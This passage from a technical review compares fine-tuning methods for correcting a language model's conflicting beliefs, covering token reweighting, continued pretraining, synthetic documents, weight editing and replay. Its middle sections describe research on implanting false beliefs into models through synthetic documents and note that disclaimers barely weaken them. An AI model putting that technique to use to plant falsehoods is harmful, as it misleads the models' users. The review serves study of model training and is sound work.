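Here $p^*$ is the probability that an expert would write the same token. If $p^*$ is 95% and the model gives the token 1%, the coefficient is 7.5. If $p^*$ is also 1%, the coefficient is zero. The coefficient therefore separates a needed correction from an odd choice of words, which is what a developer facing a conflict wants. But $p^*$ is unknown, so InfoSFT uses 0.93 for every token and loses this distinction. It then multiplies the coefficient by $p$, the model's probability for the token, and sets negative weights to zero. The weight is greatest for labels to which the model gives a probability of about 57%. Even with the exact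 $p^*$, the label in the first example would get a weight of only 0.075 because of the factor $p$.

DFT and most of these methods recalculate the weights as the model changes. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) found that this creates a feedback loop in which tokens that start out probable get more training and become nearly certain, while improbable ones get less and less. PriFT takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. PriFT-prob uses the label's original probability, $p_0$, as the weight. PriFT-mass adds up the original probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the label, including the label itself, and trains on the token only if this total, $m_0$, is at least 0.5. The extra computation is one pass through the data.

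The table compares the weights for three kinds of token. Its last column repeats the 28-step calculation for the conflict, with the same step size for every method.

| Method | Weight | Conflict: label 1%, rival 99% | Gap: 20 tokens at 5% each | Known: label 99% | Steps to draw level in the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| EAFT | $H^{\text{top-20}}/\ln 20$ | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | about 390 |
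| DFT | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 | about 540 |
| ProFit, with $\tau = 0.1$ | 1 if $p > \tau$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | never |
| RankTuner, general tasks | $(p\,s)^{-K}$ | 6.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | about 13 |
| RankTuner, mathematics | $p\,(p\,s)^{-K}$ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.99 | about 150 |
| InfoSFT | $p\,\big[2.59 - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\big]$, at least 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0 | about 90 |
| PriFT-prob | $p_0$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 | about 2,800 |
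| PriFT-mass | 1 if $m_0 \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |

Only the general version of RankTuner speeds up the correction. The other methods favor the model's old answer, and PriFT does so most strongly because its loss weights never rise. This limits the direct effect of a token's own loss, but training on other tokens can still change the answer because all tokens share the network's parameters.

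PriFT-mass and EAFT are the only methods here that treat the gap and the conflict very differently. DFT and ProFit depend only on the label's probability, so they treat a 1% label the same whether the model strongly prefers one other token or spreads its probability evenly over a hundred. PriFT-mass can still drop a token when the model has no settled answer. For example, if four options have probabilities of 32%, 30%, 28% and 10%, it drops the token if the label is either of the last two.

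### Head-to-head results in mathematics

Four studies give a fairly direct comparison. Besides *PriFT* and *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, they are Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, who examined when different losses work best, and Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, who introduced a method called SCALE. All four fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from the NuminaMath collection and tested it on the same five sets of problems. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

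| Study | Before training | SFT | EAFT | DFT | Study's own best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Qiu and colleagues | 20.2 | 22.7 | – | 36.5 | 38.2 (only tokens with $p \ge 0.2$) |
| *Probability-Entropy Calibration* | 15.1 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 34.6 | 37.3 (RankTuner) |
| Wang and colleagues | 21.0 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 40.7 (PriFT-mass) |
| Li, He and colleagues | 10.0 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 37.5 | 43.6 (SCALE) |

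The studies agree closely on the established methods. EAFT does about as well as ordinary SFT, and DFT adds 11 to 16 points. Each study's own method beats both, but that result is less informative because the method's inventors ran the test. RankTuner's lead is also doubtful for this model. TALR, another method that lowers the weight of improbable tokens, averaged 37.5% in the same study. ProFit beat DFT in Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 models but trailed it in Li, He and colleagues' tests.

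Diao and colleagues, by contrast, found that DFT scored below ordinary SFT in mathematics for all three of their models, by 11 points for the largest. For two of the models, DFT also lost more general ability. They started from models already tuned to follow instructions and trained them for ten epochs, using only correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. The other studies mostly started from models without instruction tuning and trained for a single epoch on more varied solutions. Ignoring unusual wording may help more in that setting.

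DFT's advantage also depends on how researchers sample the answers. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that DFT makes a model's predictions almost deterministic. This helps when a test averages over random samples, because the model makes fewer random slips. When the model always chose its most probable token, ordinary SFT beat DFT on MATH-500 for two of three models, although DFT won clearly for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DFT also reduced the range of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve. Wang and colleagues found that the model solved 64.1% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 55.5% after ordinary SFT, 53.9% after DFT and 69.6% after PriFT-mass.

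Results vary by model family too. Across mathematics, science questions and instruction following, ProFit beat ordinary SFT by an average of 10.9 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, but by only 0.5 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the Qwen gain came from avoiding the damage done by ordinary SFT, which cut that model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.5% to 55.4%.

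### How much the model already knows about the domain

Li, Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these differences. They studied a family of losses

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The loss gradient with respect to the label's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary SFT gradient, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the DFT gradient. Higher values of $\alpha$ concentrate training on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

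They compared the two losses in three domains, which they ranked by the average probability the untrained model gave to the label tokens:

| Domain | Average label probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | DFT's loss better by 4 to 16 points |
| Medical reasoning | about 0.50 | Within 2 points of each other |
| Puzzles made of text art | about 0.01 | Ordinary SFT better |

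The puzzles show words in large letters drawn with keyboard characters, which the models had hardly seen in pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them after ordinary SFT and none after training with DFT's loss. The best loss also depended on model size: in general instruction tuning, ordinary SFT was better for a model with 3 billion parameters, but DFT's loss overtook it as model size increased to 14 billion.

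An experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose answers begin with a marker that opens a passage of reasoning. Qwen gave this marker such a low probability that it hardly learned the format from DFT or InfoSFT. On problems from a high school competition, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 52.4% with ordinary SFT and to 47.5% with InfoSFT, but fell to 38.1% with DFT. One epoch of ordinary SFT made the format probable enough for InfoSFT to refine it in a second epoch. This combination reached 50.9% and gave the best results on a harder competition.

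For knowledge conflicts, the average probability in a domain is a poor basis for choosing a loss. A model that is right about 90% of medical facts counts as strong in medicine, so a developer who relied on the average would choose DFT's loss. But the other 10% may include the confident mistakes that the developer wants to correct, and DFT would leave most of those in place. Li, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that predicted probability is an unreliable measure of capability when a model is miscalibrated or confidently wrong.

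### Scaling or reversing a finished update

In September 2026, Li, He and colleagues pointed out a limit that all these weights share. With a weight of zero or more, the loss on a token can raise the label's logit, lower the others, or do nothing, but it can't lower the label's logit. Giving later examples a lower weight doesn't undo anything harmful the model has already learned. They note that their objection doesn't apply to methods that subtract the loss on harmful tokens, and that training on one token can have any effect on another.

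SCALE therefore intervenes after fine-tuning. It first trains a LoRA adapter with the ordinary loss, then freezes both the original weights $W$ and the learned change $\Delta W$. A small gate calculates a multiplier $\lambda$ for each token and each part of the network, so that an input $h$ produces

$$W h + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the fine-tuned model is unchanged, and with $\lambda = 0$ the update has no effect. Values in between weaken the update, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values reverse it. The gates are trained on 20,000 examples solely to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. The loss at this stage doesn't include the labels.

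SCALE assumes that useful parts of an update make the model more certain and harmful parts make it less certain. Li, He and colleagues show with a two-answer model that this holds only if the model already favors the right answer. Otherwise, the reverse is true. Suppose the old answer had 99% and fine-tuning raised the correct label from 1% to 60%. The gate can lower the entropy by exaggerating the update until the label exceeds 99%. If fine-tuning raised the label only to 40%, the gate lowers the entropy by weakening the update, which restores the old answer. SCALE would thus complete the corrections that had already made the correct label more likely than the old answer and undo the others. Real gates share their parameters across many tokens, so they wouldn't follow this pattern exactly for each fact.

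Reversal seems to help in mathematics. When the researchers prevented negative multipliers in the trained gates, accuracy fell by 17 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 9 points for the 7B version. But in one test on code, preventing them raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

SCALE's true lead over DFT is probably smaller than the published one. Li, He and colleagues trained gates with 42 ranges for $\lambda$ and reported the range that scored best on the test problems. A repeat with three random seeds gave a similar lead, but it used a range chosen by the same search.

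Their test of general ability is also weak evidence about forgetting, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score for all three models. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions and the most factual of the three tests, SCALE scored below ordinary LoRA training for every model, by 4.6 points for the 7B model and by at most one point for the other two. EAFT scored highest among the fine-tuned versions of each model, mostly by small margins.

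### Tests on facts

None of these studies tested its method specifically on factual conflicts. That would require sorting the training questions by whether the base model confidently contradicted the label, checking whether the model or the label was right, and counting how many true corrections the model learned and how many false labels it did not learn. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where an improbable token often just reflects a different way to write a correct solution.

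The closest available evidence comes from medical questions. In Diao and colleagues' medical experiment, EAFT and ordinary SFT each improved accuracy by about one point, which is too little to show how either method affects a model's medical beliefs. In Li, Qiu and colleagues' medical tests, ordinary SFT did slightly better than DFT's loss for three of four models.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues is more revealing. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, using the untrained model's probabilities to choose which tokens to include in the loss, and averaged its accuracy on three medical tests:

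| Tokens in the loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 31.4% |
| All, equally weighted | 33.4% |
| All, weighted by original probability (PriFT-prob) | 35.8% |
| Most probable half | 30.6% |
| Least probable half | 35.7% |
| Half with the highest entropy | 33.9% |
| Half with the lowest entropy | 27.4% |

On medical data, the least probable tokens were far more useful than the most probable ones. In mathematics, by contrast, Li, Qiu and colleagues got some of their best results by training on only the most probable 10% of tokens. The medical result makes sense if the improbable tokens were often facts that the model lacked, and it is evidence against using ProFit's mask on factual data. Liu and colleagues may have seen the same problem on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy declined slightly as they raised the threshold. They attribute the decline to rare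 names falling below it.

Training on the lowest-entropy half of the tokens left the model worse than no training. Tokens that the model already predicts correctly produce almost no gradient, so most of the gradient in that half must have come from tokens where the model confidently predicted a different token. This fits Diao and colleagues' view that confident conflicts do harm, and Zhong and colleagues' finding that training on the most conflicting quarter of the examples ruined their models. But PriFT-prob, which also gives low weights to improbable tokens, did slightly better than training on the least probable half, so the experiment doesn't settle how much weight such tokens should have.

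A developer who has checked the flagged conflicts could use EAFT for most of the data and set the weight to 1 on tokens where a verified label corrects the model. In the president example, the weight on "Joe" would rise from 0.08 to 1. None of these studies tried this approach. The exempted tokens would again produce the large gradients that Diao and colleagues link to forgetting, so it is most promising when there are few corrections compared with the rest of the data.

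## Correcting the belief by continued pretraining

Dropping, rewriting or reweighting examples leaves the model's old belief in place when fine-tuning starts. When the label is right, a developer can instead correct the belief before fine-tuning, so that the label no longer contradicts it. The usual method is continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on ordinary documents that state the correct fact.

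### From flagged errors to a training corpus

Xue and colleagues correct conflicts in five steps:

1. They flag the training questions that the base model answers confidently but differently from the label.
2. For each one, they retrieve documents from Wikipedia and specialist sources.
3. They mix these documents with general text.
4. They continue pretraining the base model on the mixture.
5. They fine-tune the resulting model on the original dataset.

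They don't give the proportions of the mixture for conflicts. In their related procedure for gaps in knowledge, 80% of the mixture is general text from OpenWebText (web pages linked from Reddit) and BookCorpus (books). The other 20% is documents about the missing knowledge, an average of 20 for each unknown entity, which they collect through Wikidata, Google Search and OpenAI's o1 model. They look for background and explanations and avoid text taken directly from the failed training examples.

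The procedure assumes that every flagged label is right. In the invented dataset from earlier sections, 27% of the flagged labels are wrong. Reliable documents about the questions with wrong labels would support the model's answers, and fine-tuning would contradict both the documents and the model. If a language model wrote the documents from the wrong labels instead, continued pretraining would teach the model falsehoods. The developer therefore has to determine whether the label or the model's answer is wrong before collecting any text.

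### Why documents might succeed where a label fails

The label "Joe Biden" trains a model on two tokens that follow one question. The model can lower its loss on those tokens by learning to give that answer to that question, without changing much else. GPT-2 did something like this in Clemente and colleagues' experiments, often failing on paraphrases of the facts it had learned.

Documents such as news reports, biographies and histories state the same fact in different ways, along with its consequences. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) notes that models need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. It also cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Varied documents can state the fact in both directions.

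Documents can also reconcile the new fact with the old one, which a bare label does not do. An article about the January 2021 inauguration is consistent with Donald Trump having been president before it, so the model can keep its knowledge of his term and learn when it ended. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, text that described a coherent world replaced an old belief more thoroughly than text that only asserted the new one.

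The advantage is smaller than the length of the documents suggests. Most words in an article aren't about the disputed fact. Once the article has named Biden, the model can predict later mentions from the first one, so they produce little gradient.

The best evidence that labels alone are insufficient comes from work on gaps in models' knowledge. Xue and colleagues tried to fill gaps in medicine, law, technology and finance by increasing the number of fine-tuning passes from two to ten, and separately by continued pretraining before fine-tuning. The extra passes raised the models' scores by 1.0 to 1.4 points, and continued pretraining raised them by 7.9 to 8.7. The models learned 63% to 68% of the missing knowledge with two passes, 64% to 70% with ten, and 81% to 84% with continued pretraining. No such comparison exists for conflicts.

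### Results for Qwen and LLaMA2

For conflicts, Xue and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets. The table gives accuracy, and the share of training questions that count as conflicts, before and after continued pretraining:

| Model and measure | ARC (science) | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | MedMCQA (medicine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B, accuracy | 68.1 → 70.9% | 74.5 → 76.9% | 70.3 → 72.2% | 61.2 → 63.7% |
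| Qwen-7B, conflicts | 12.3 → 8.8% | 10.1 → 7.3% | 11.7 → 8.8% | 14.5 → 10.7% |
| Qwen-14B, accuracy | 71.2 → 73.7% | 76.8 → 79.1% | 72.1 → 74.0% | 63.1 → 65.3% |
| Qwen-14B, conflicts | 11.2 → 8.0% | 9.3 → 6.8% | 10.8 → 8.2% | 13.1 → 9.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 66.3 → 68.8% | 72.8 → 75.3% | 68.9 → 71.1% | 58.9 → 61.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B, conflicts | 13.1 → 9.5% | 10.7 → 7.7% | 12.3 → 9.2% | 15.2 → 11.2% |
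| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 69.1 → 71.3% | 75.2 → 77.3% | 70.5 → 72.1% | 61.1 → 63.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B, conflicts | 12.5 → 9.2% | 9.8 → 7.1% | 11.5 → 8.7% | 14.3 → 10.6% |

Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all sixteen cases. The conflict rate fell by 24% to 29%, so about three quarters of the conflicts remained.

The relative reductions are oddly similar across datasets. SocialIQA's conflict rate fell by 24% to 25%, compared with 26% to 29% for ARC. Reference works contain the answers to many science and medical questions, but they rarely cover how people would feel or react in everyday situations, which is what SocialIQA tests. If the retrieved facts caused most of the reduction, SocialIQA should have improved much less than the other datasets. Part of the effect may therefore have little to do with the content of the retrieved documents.

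### Changed answers or lower confidence?

When conflicts are counted with a fixed confidence threshold, the count can fall even if the model doesn't change a single answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.82. If continued pretraining lowers this to 0.78, the question no longer counts as a conflict, but the model's answer is still wrong.

Small shifts of this kind could account for the whole reduction. If the threshold for flagging an answer is 0.8 and the confidence of the flagged answers is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, a drop of five percentage points in confidence would remove a quarter of the conflicts. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same even spread above it, the drop would have to be 12.5 points. The actual threshold is unknown.

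Continued pretraining on general text could well lower a model's confidence. If the Qwen and LLaMA2 models were already instruction-tuned, which tends to make models overconfident, further pretraining on almost any text might have made them less sure of their wrong answers. That would be useful, but it would calibrate the models' confidence without correcting their beliefs.

The higher accuracy is evidence that some answers changed. On average, accuracy rose by 2.3 points while the conflict rate fell by 3.2 points. If accuracy on the training questions rose by the same amount, and few right answers became wrong, then in roughly 30% of the conflicts that disappeared, the answer was still wrong but had fallen below the threshold. For LLaMA2-13B on MedMCQA, the share would be about half.

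A developer can avoid the problem by tracking each originally flagged question individually. The model may now prefer the label, its old answer, or a third answer. Only a preference for the label counts as a correction, regardless of the model's confidence.

Xue and colleagues also report no run with general text alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the retrieved documents and how much from extra pretraining of any kind. The similar results for SocialIQA make this control especially important.

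The retrieved documents could also have contained test answers. All four datasets are public, and a web search for a medical exam question can easily lead to a page that reprints dozens of such questions with their answers. The sizes listed for ARC (7,787 questions) and CommonsenseQA (12,247) cover the complete collections, including the test questions. If the researchers searched for conflicts in the complete collections, they may have retrieved documents about the same questions they later used to measure accuracy. They report no check for overlap. Even modest leakage could matter because the gains are only about two points.

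### OLMo2's losses on general tests

Xue and colleagues report no general benchmarks for the Qwen and LLaMA2 models, but they do for OLMo2-7B. Its continued pretraining covered both gaps and conflicts, which they had identified by comparing the fine-tuning data with OLMo2's pretraining corpus. It scored lower on all six tests afterwards:

| Test | Change after continued pretraining | Related fine-tuning data missing from the corpus | Related fine-tuning data in conflict with the corpus |
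| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH (reasoning) | −1.2 | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| AGIEval (exams for humans) | −2.9 | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | −3.5 | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | −4.3 | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −6.8 | 21.5% | 11.6% |
| Multilingual MMLU | −8.1 | 23.1% | 15.4% |

The paper reports these changes as percentages without giving the scores, so they may be relative. A relative loss of 8.1% would lower a score of 50% by about four points.

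These results contradict the paper's main text, which concludes that continued pretraining on a carefully balanced corpus can add specialist knowledge without harming general language understanding. The main text also describes OLMo2 as improving in the areas where its knowledge had the most gaps, but the table shows its largest losses in those areas.

Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was reorganizing its knowledge to accommodate new and contradictory information, and that this may have temporarily disrupted its other abilities. The losses fit the first suggestion. Across the six tests, they correlate at 0.98 with the conflict rate and 0.96 with the share of missing knowledge, though six tests are too few to separate the effects of the two. There is no evidence that the disruption was temporary. Showing that would have required testing the model again after further training.

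The researchers chose the new documents to fill gaps and resolve conflicts in the same areas where the scores fell, which also weakens their explanation that the losses were a tradeoff for targeted improvements. If the documents had taught the model useful professional knowledge, its scores on Natural Questions and GPQA should have been the most likely to rise.

Ordinary forgetting is a simpler explanation. OpenWebText and BookCorpus are almost entirely in English and contain little graduate-level science. If the researchers also used them for OLMo2, the general text would have done little to maintain the abilities that declined most. OLMo2's own pretraining corpus was available and would have been a better source. A run with general text alone would again have helped distinguish these explanations.

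The evidence that OLMo2's beliefs changed consists of six examples. After continued pretraining, the model was more likely to name Joe Biden as president and to describe a headshake in India as a possible sign of agreement. The paper gives no rates for these changes. Some of the examples aren't corrections. In one, the model moved from string theory toward loop quantum gravity as the best approach to quantum gravity, a question physicists haven't settled.

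### Writing many documents from a few

Retrieval works only if enough suitable documents exist. Yang and colleagues studied how to teach a model the contents of a small collection of 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens in total. Their method, EntiGraph, prompts a language model to list the people, places and concepts in each text, and then to write new documents about how pairs and triplets of them are related in the text. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the originals.

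They trained Llama 3 8B on these documents and some general text, then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals without letting it consult them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The model without this training scored 60.4% when it could look up passages while answering, so training on the synthetic documents produced a gain about 80% as large as lookup did. Combining the two gave 62.6%.

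Training on the original texts alone made the model worse. The researchers suggest that the texts were too narrow in style, which may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that they expressed each fact in too few ways. Simple paraphrases helped, but adding more of them raised accuracy much more slowly than adding EntiGraph's text did.

EntiGraph adds no new facts, so its success needs an explanation. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on the passages may learn both links without learning that A is related to C. A synthetic document about A and C makes the connection explicit. Yang and colleagues model this as a graph in which accuracy after $t$ synthetic documents is roughly

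$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations stated directly in the originals, and $C$ is the share that follows from them. These implied relations fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the relative size of group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one more document supplies a given relation in that group. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at $p + C$. The formula fits the measured accuracy well.

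This experiment is about gaps. The researchers deliberately chose obscure texts, so the model had few beliefs about them to overcome.

### Replacing a belief the model already holds

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether training on documents can override a model's existing knowledge. They used 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and usually taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one claim at a time. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revised them for consistency. They then used LoRA to train the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They call the method synthetic document finetuning.

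They defined the depth of a belief by three properties and tested each in several ways:

- Generality: the model uses the claim when it writes code for a smart oven, explains safety rules in a bakery or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: the model maintains the claim when told to reason from first principles, when asked to find errors in a text that contains it, and through a debate with another model.
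- Internal representation: probes trained to separate true from false statements classify the claim as true.

Training on synthetic documents generally produced beliefs with all three properties, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. An unmodified model instructed to believe a claim applied it well in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

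A stricter test showed differences that the ordinary probes missed. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B twenty false and twenty true facts, and trained probes specifically to tell false statements from true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts, but none of those about events after the model's original training and only two of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probes could also have relied on stylistic quirks in the synthetic documents.

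True corrections should usually be easier to teach than these false claims, because they agree with the model's other knowledge. The false claims about earlier events are probably the closest match to an ordinary conflict, since they were plausible but contradicted the training data. The probability the model assigned to the new answer beforehand predicted success well, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. A label to which the model assigns a probability of 1% should therefore be harder to teach than one at 20%.

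### How many documents does a correction take?

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the new belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Xue and colleagues collected about 20 documents per entity for gaps. If they used a similar number for conflicts, they had at least 100 times less text about each fact, which could explain why three quarters of the conflicts remained. The comparison is rough, because Slocum and colleagues were teaching detailed stories rather than short answers. They also found that training many times on a smaller set of documents works nearly as well if the claim is plausible. For one highly implausible claim, however, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

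The cost is manageable for a few hundred corrections. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. In the invented dataset, 466 correct labels contradict the model. At 2,000 documents each, they would require 932,000 documents, which would cost roughly $370 to $1,900. Those documents would total about 466 million tokens, close to the size of the EntiGraph corpus. It is uncertain whether hundreds of permanent corrections would work together, since the largest set that Slocum and colleagues describe teaching one model at once had 40 facts.

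When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that used the claim indirectly. A developer who tests only the original question could miss this effect of less varied documents.

How reliable a document appears has little effect on whether the model believes it. Adding well-known institutions or removing all names made almost no difference. Even a warning at the top of each document that its contents were false weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. A model can therefore learn a mistake from an inaccurate document about as well as it can learn a correction from an accurate one.

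### Side effects on the model's other knowledge

A model trained on thousands of documents about one fact tends to bring it up too often. For example, a model trained on a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in an equal number of web pages reduced this tendency. Putting a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document, without training the model to predict the marker, reduced it further. The model seems to learn the fact but raise the subject mainly when the marker is present. Neither change weakened belief in the fact much, but the final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original did.

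General benchmarks can miss another kind of damage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. Scores on MMLU, GPQA and the school mathematics test GSM8K stayed within noise of the original model's, but the trained models were much worse at judging whether names were real or fictional. This may be because synthetic documents often treat invented researchers and institutions as real.

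Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt before each document. The model learned to accept new facts stated in the prompt. When asked simple questions about facts it had not trained on, it answered as if they were true, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, it abandoned a fact more easily than a model trained on documents about that one fact did.

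This method doesn't correct a belief permanently, because the fact has to be in the prompt. But a model trained this way on documents about thousands of false facts showed no measurable loss on MMLU, GPQA or GSM8K, and it kept most of its ability to recognize invented names. Training on text that contradicts a model's knowledge therefore doesn't inevitably cause losses like OLMo2's. The comparison is limited because each false fact came with a prompt, which let the model keep its old beliefs for other occasions, and because the training data also included ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers.

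### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing tries to change one stored fact without training on documents. AlphaEdit, the editing method that Slocum and colleagues tested, treats part of the network as a table that maps the internal vector for a subject, its key $k$, to an answer. It changes the weight matrix $W$ only in directions that the keys of other stored facts don't use:

$$(W + \Delta P)\,k_{\text{old}} = W k_{\text{old}}, \quad \text{because } P\,k_{\text{old}} = 0$$

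Here $\Delta$ is the proposed edit and $P$ is a projection that removes the part of $\Delta$ that would affect the old keys. AlphaEdit is designed to eliminate the key overlap that causes interference in the simple memory model described earlier.

In Slocum and colleagues' tests, the edited models often learned one aspect of a claim but did not use it elsewhere. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. When told to rely on common sense, the edited model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, whereas the model trained on documents still said they had approved it. Editing with more wordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

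The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method changes simple links, such as the one between France and its capital. The researchers had to break each story into dozens of these links, which AlphaEdit can't easily connect. Many fine-tuning labels are short facts that would suit it better. But two other editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, did poorly on short facts in Clemente and colleagues' experiments. For hundreds of corrections, there is currently better evidence for training on documents than for editing.

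### Replaying old data

The main defence against forgetting in continued pretraining is replay, which means mixing some of the model's original pretraining data into the new data. Unlike self-distillation, it needs no second copy of the model during training. The newest results come from September 2026. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, adapted several models to German or legal text and compared different amounts of replay. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on German:

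| Training data | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Accuracy lost on general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| 32% replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

With 32% replay, the model learned German almost as well and kept far more of its general ability. Its loss on general text barely rose, but its test score still fell by 3.9 points. One reason may be that Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, so the researchers had to replay data from Nvidia's Nemotron models instead. Xue and colleagues also lacked their models' original data and had to choose general text to use. This result suggests that even a large share of substitute text won't preserve all of a model's general ability.

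Replay on Demand chooses the amount and content of replay during training. It gives each candidate document a score:

$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{for new documents} \\ \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{for old documents} \end{cases}$$

Each $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token. The specialist is a copy already trained on the new data, so the first score measures how much the model still has to learn. The second measures how much it has forgotten. The method trains on the documents with the highest scores. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so the method uses almost no replay, but the share of replay rises to 19–32% by the end.

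Its main advantage is that nobody has to find the right share by trial and error. When Nemotron-12B was trained on legal text, the method reduced the rise in general loss by 43% compared with a fixed share of 10%, while the model learned the new material equally well. It also protected vulnerable knowledge better by replaying the most easily forgotten kinds of text more often, at up to 2.1 times their normal frequency in the German experiment with the same model. The scoring takes extra computation, but a small model can do it for a larger one. A selection made with Qwen3.5-4B reduced Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy loss from 9.1 points to 5.0, close to the 4.4 points lost with 32% replay.

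Replay can also help a model learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay greatly reduced forgetting and, as cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), reduced the amount of target data needed by a factor of up to 2.06. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small models that moved from English to Spanish forgot less when the learning rate was low. Replay let them learn faster at a high rate without the usual forgetting. But replay can't fully make up for learning something late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that models that saw specialist text during their original pretraining kept an advantage at every level of replay.

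None of these replay experiments tried to correct a belief. The original data may contain the text that taught the model its mistake, so replay could teach it again. Replay on Demand might even select such text, because it treats a rise in loss as forgetting, and a successful correction raises the model's loss on documents that repeat the old answer. The effect should be small for long documents. If the probability of "Donald" falls from 94.7% to 4.7%, the loss on that token rises by 3.0, but this adds only 0.006 to the average over 500 tokens. In a 20-token question and answer, it adds 0.15, which could be enough to bring the example back into training. A developer can search the replay data for short texts that state the old answer and remove them before replay.

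## Testing the fine-tuned model and recalibrating its confidence

Whatever treatment a developer chooses, testing the result takes three measurements, because any one of them can improve while another gets worse.

| Measurement | Questions to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Errors on the conflicting facts | Every flagged fact with a verified label, in wordings that were not in the training data |
| Retention | Facts the base model knew, including some linked to the corrected ones, and tests of general ability |
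| Confidence calibration | New questions of the kind users will ask, with the conflicting facts scored separately |

### Choosing the questions

Test questions must be worded differently from the training examples because a model can learn a sentence without learning the fact it states, as GPT-2 often did in Clemente and colleagues' experiments. The developer should ask both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, since a model may write the label but still assign a higher probability to its old answer. The developer then classifies each response as the label, the old answer or neither.

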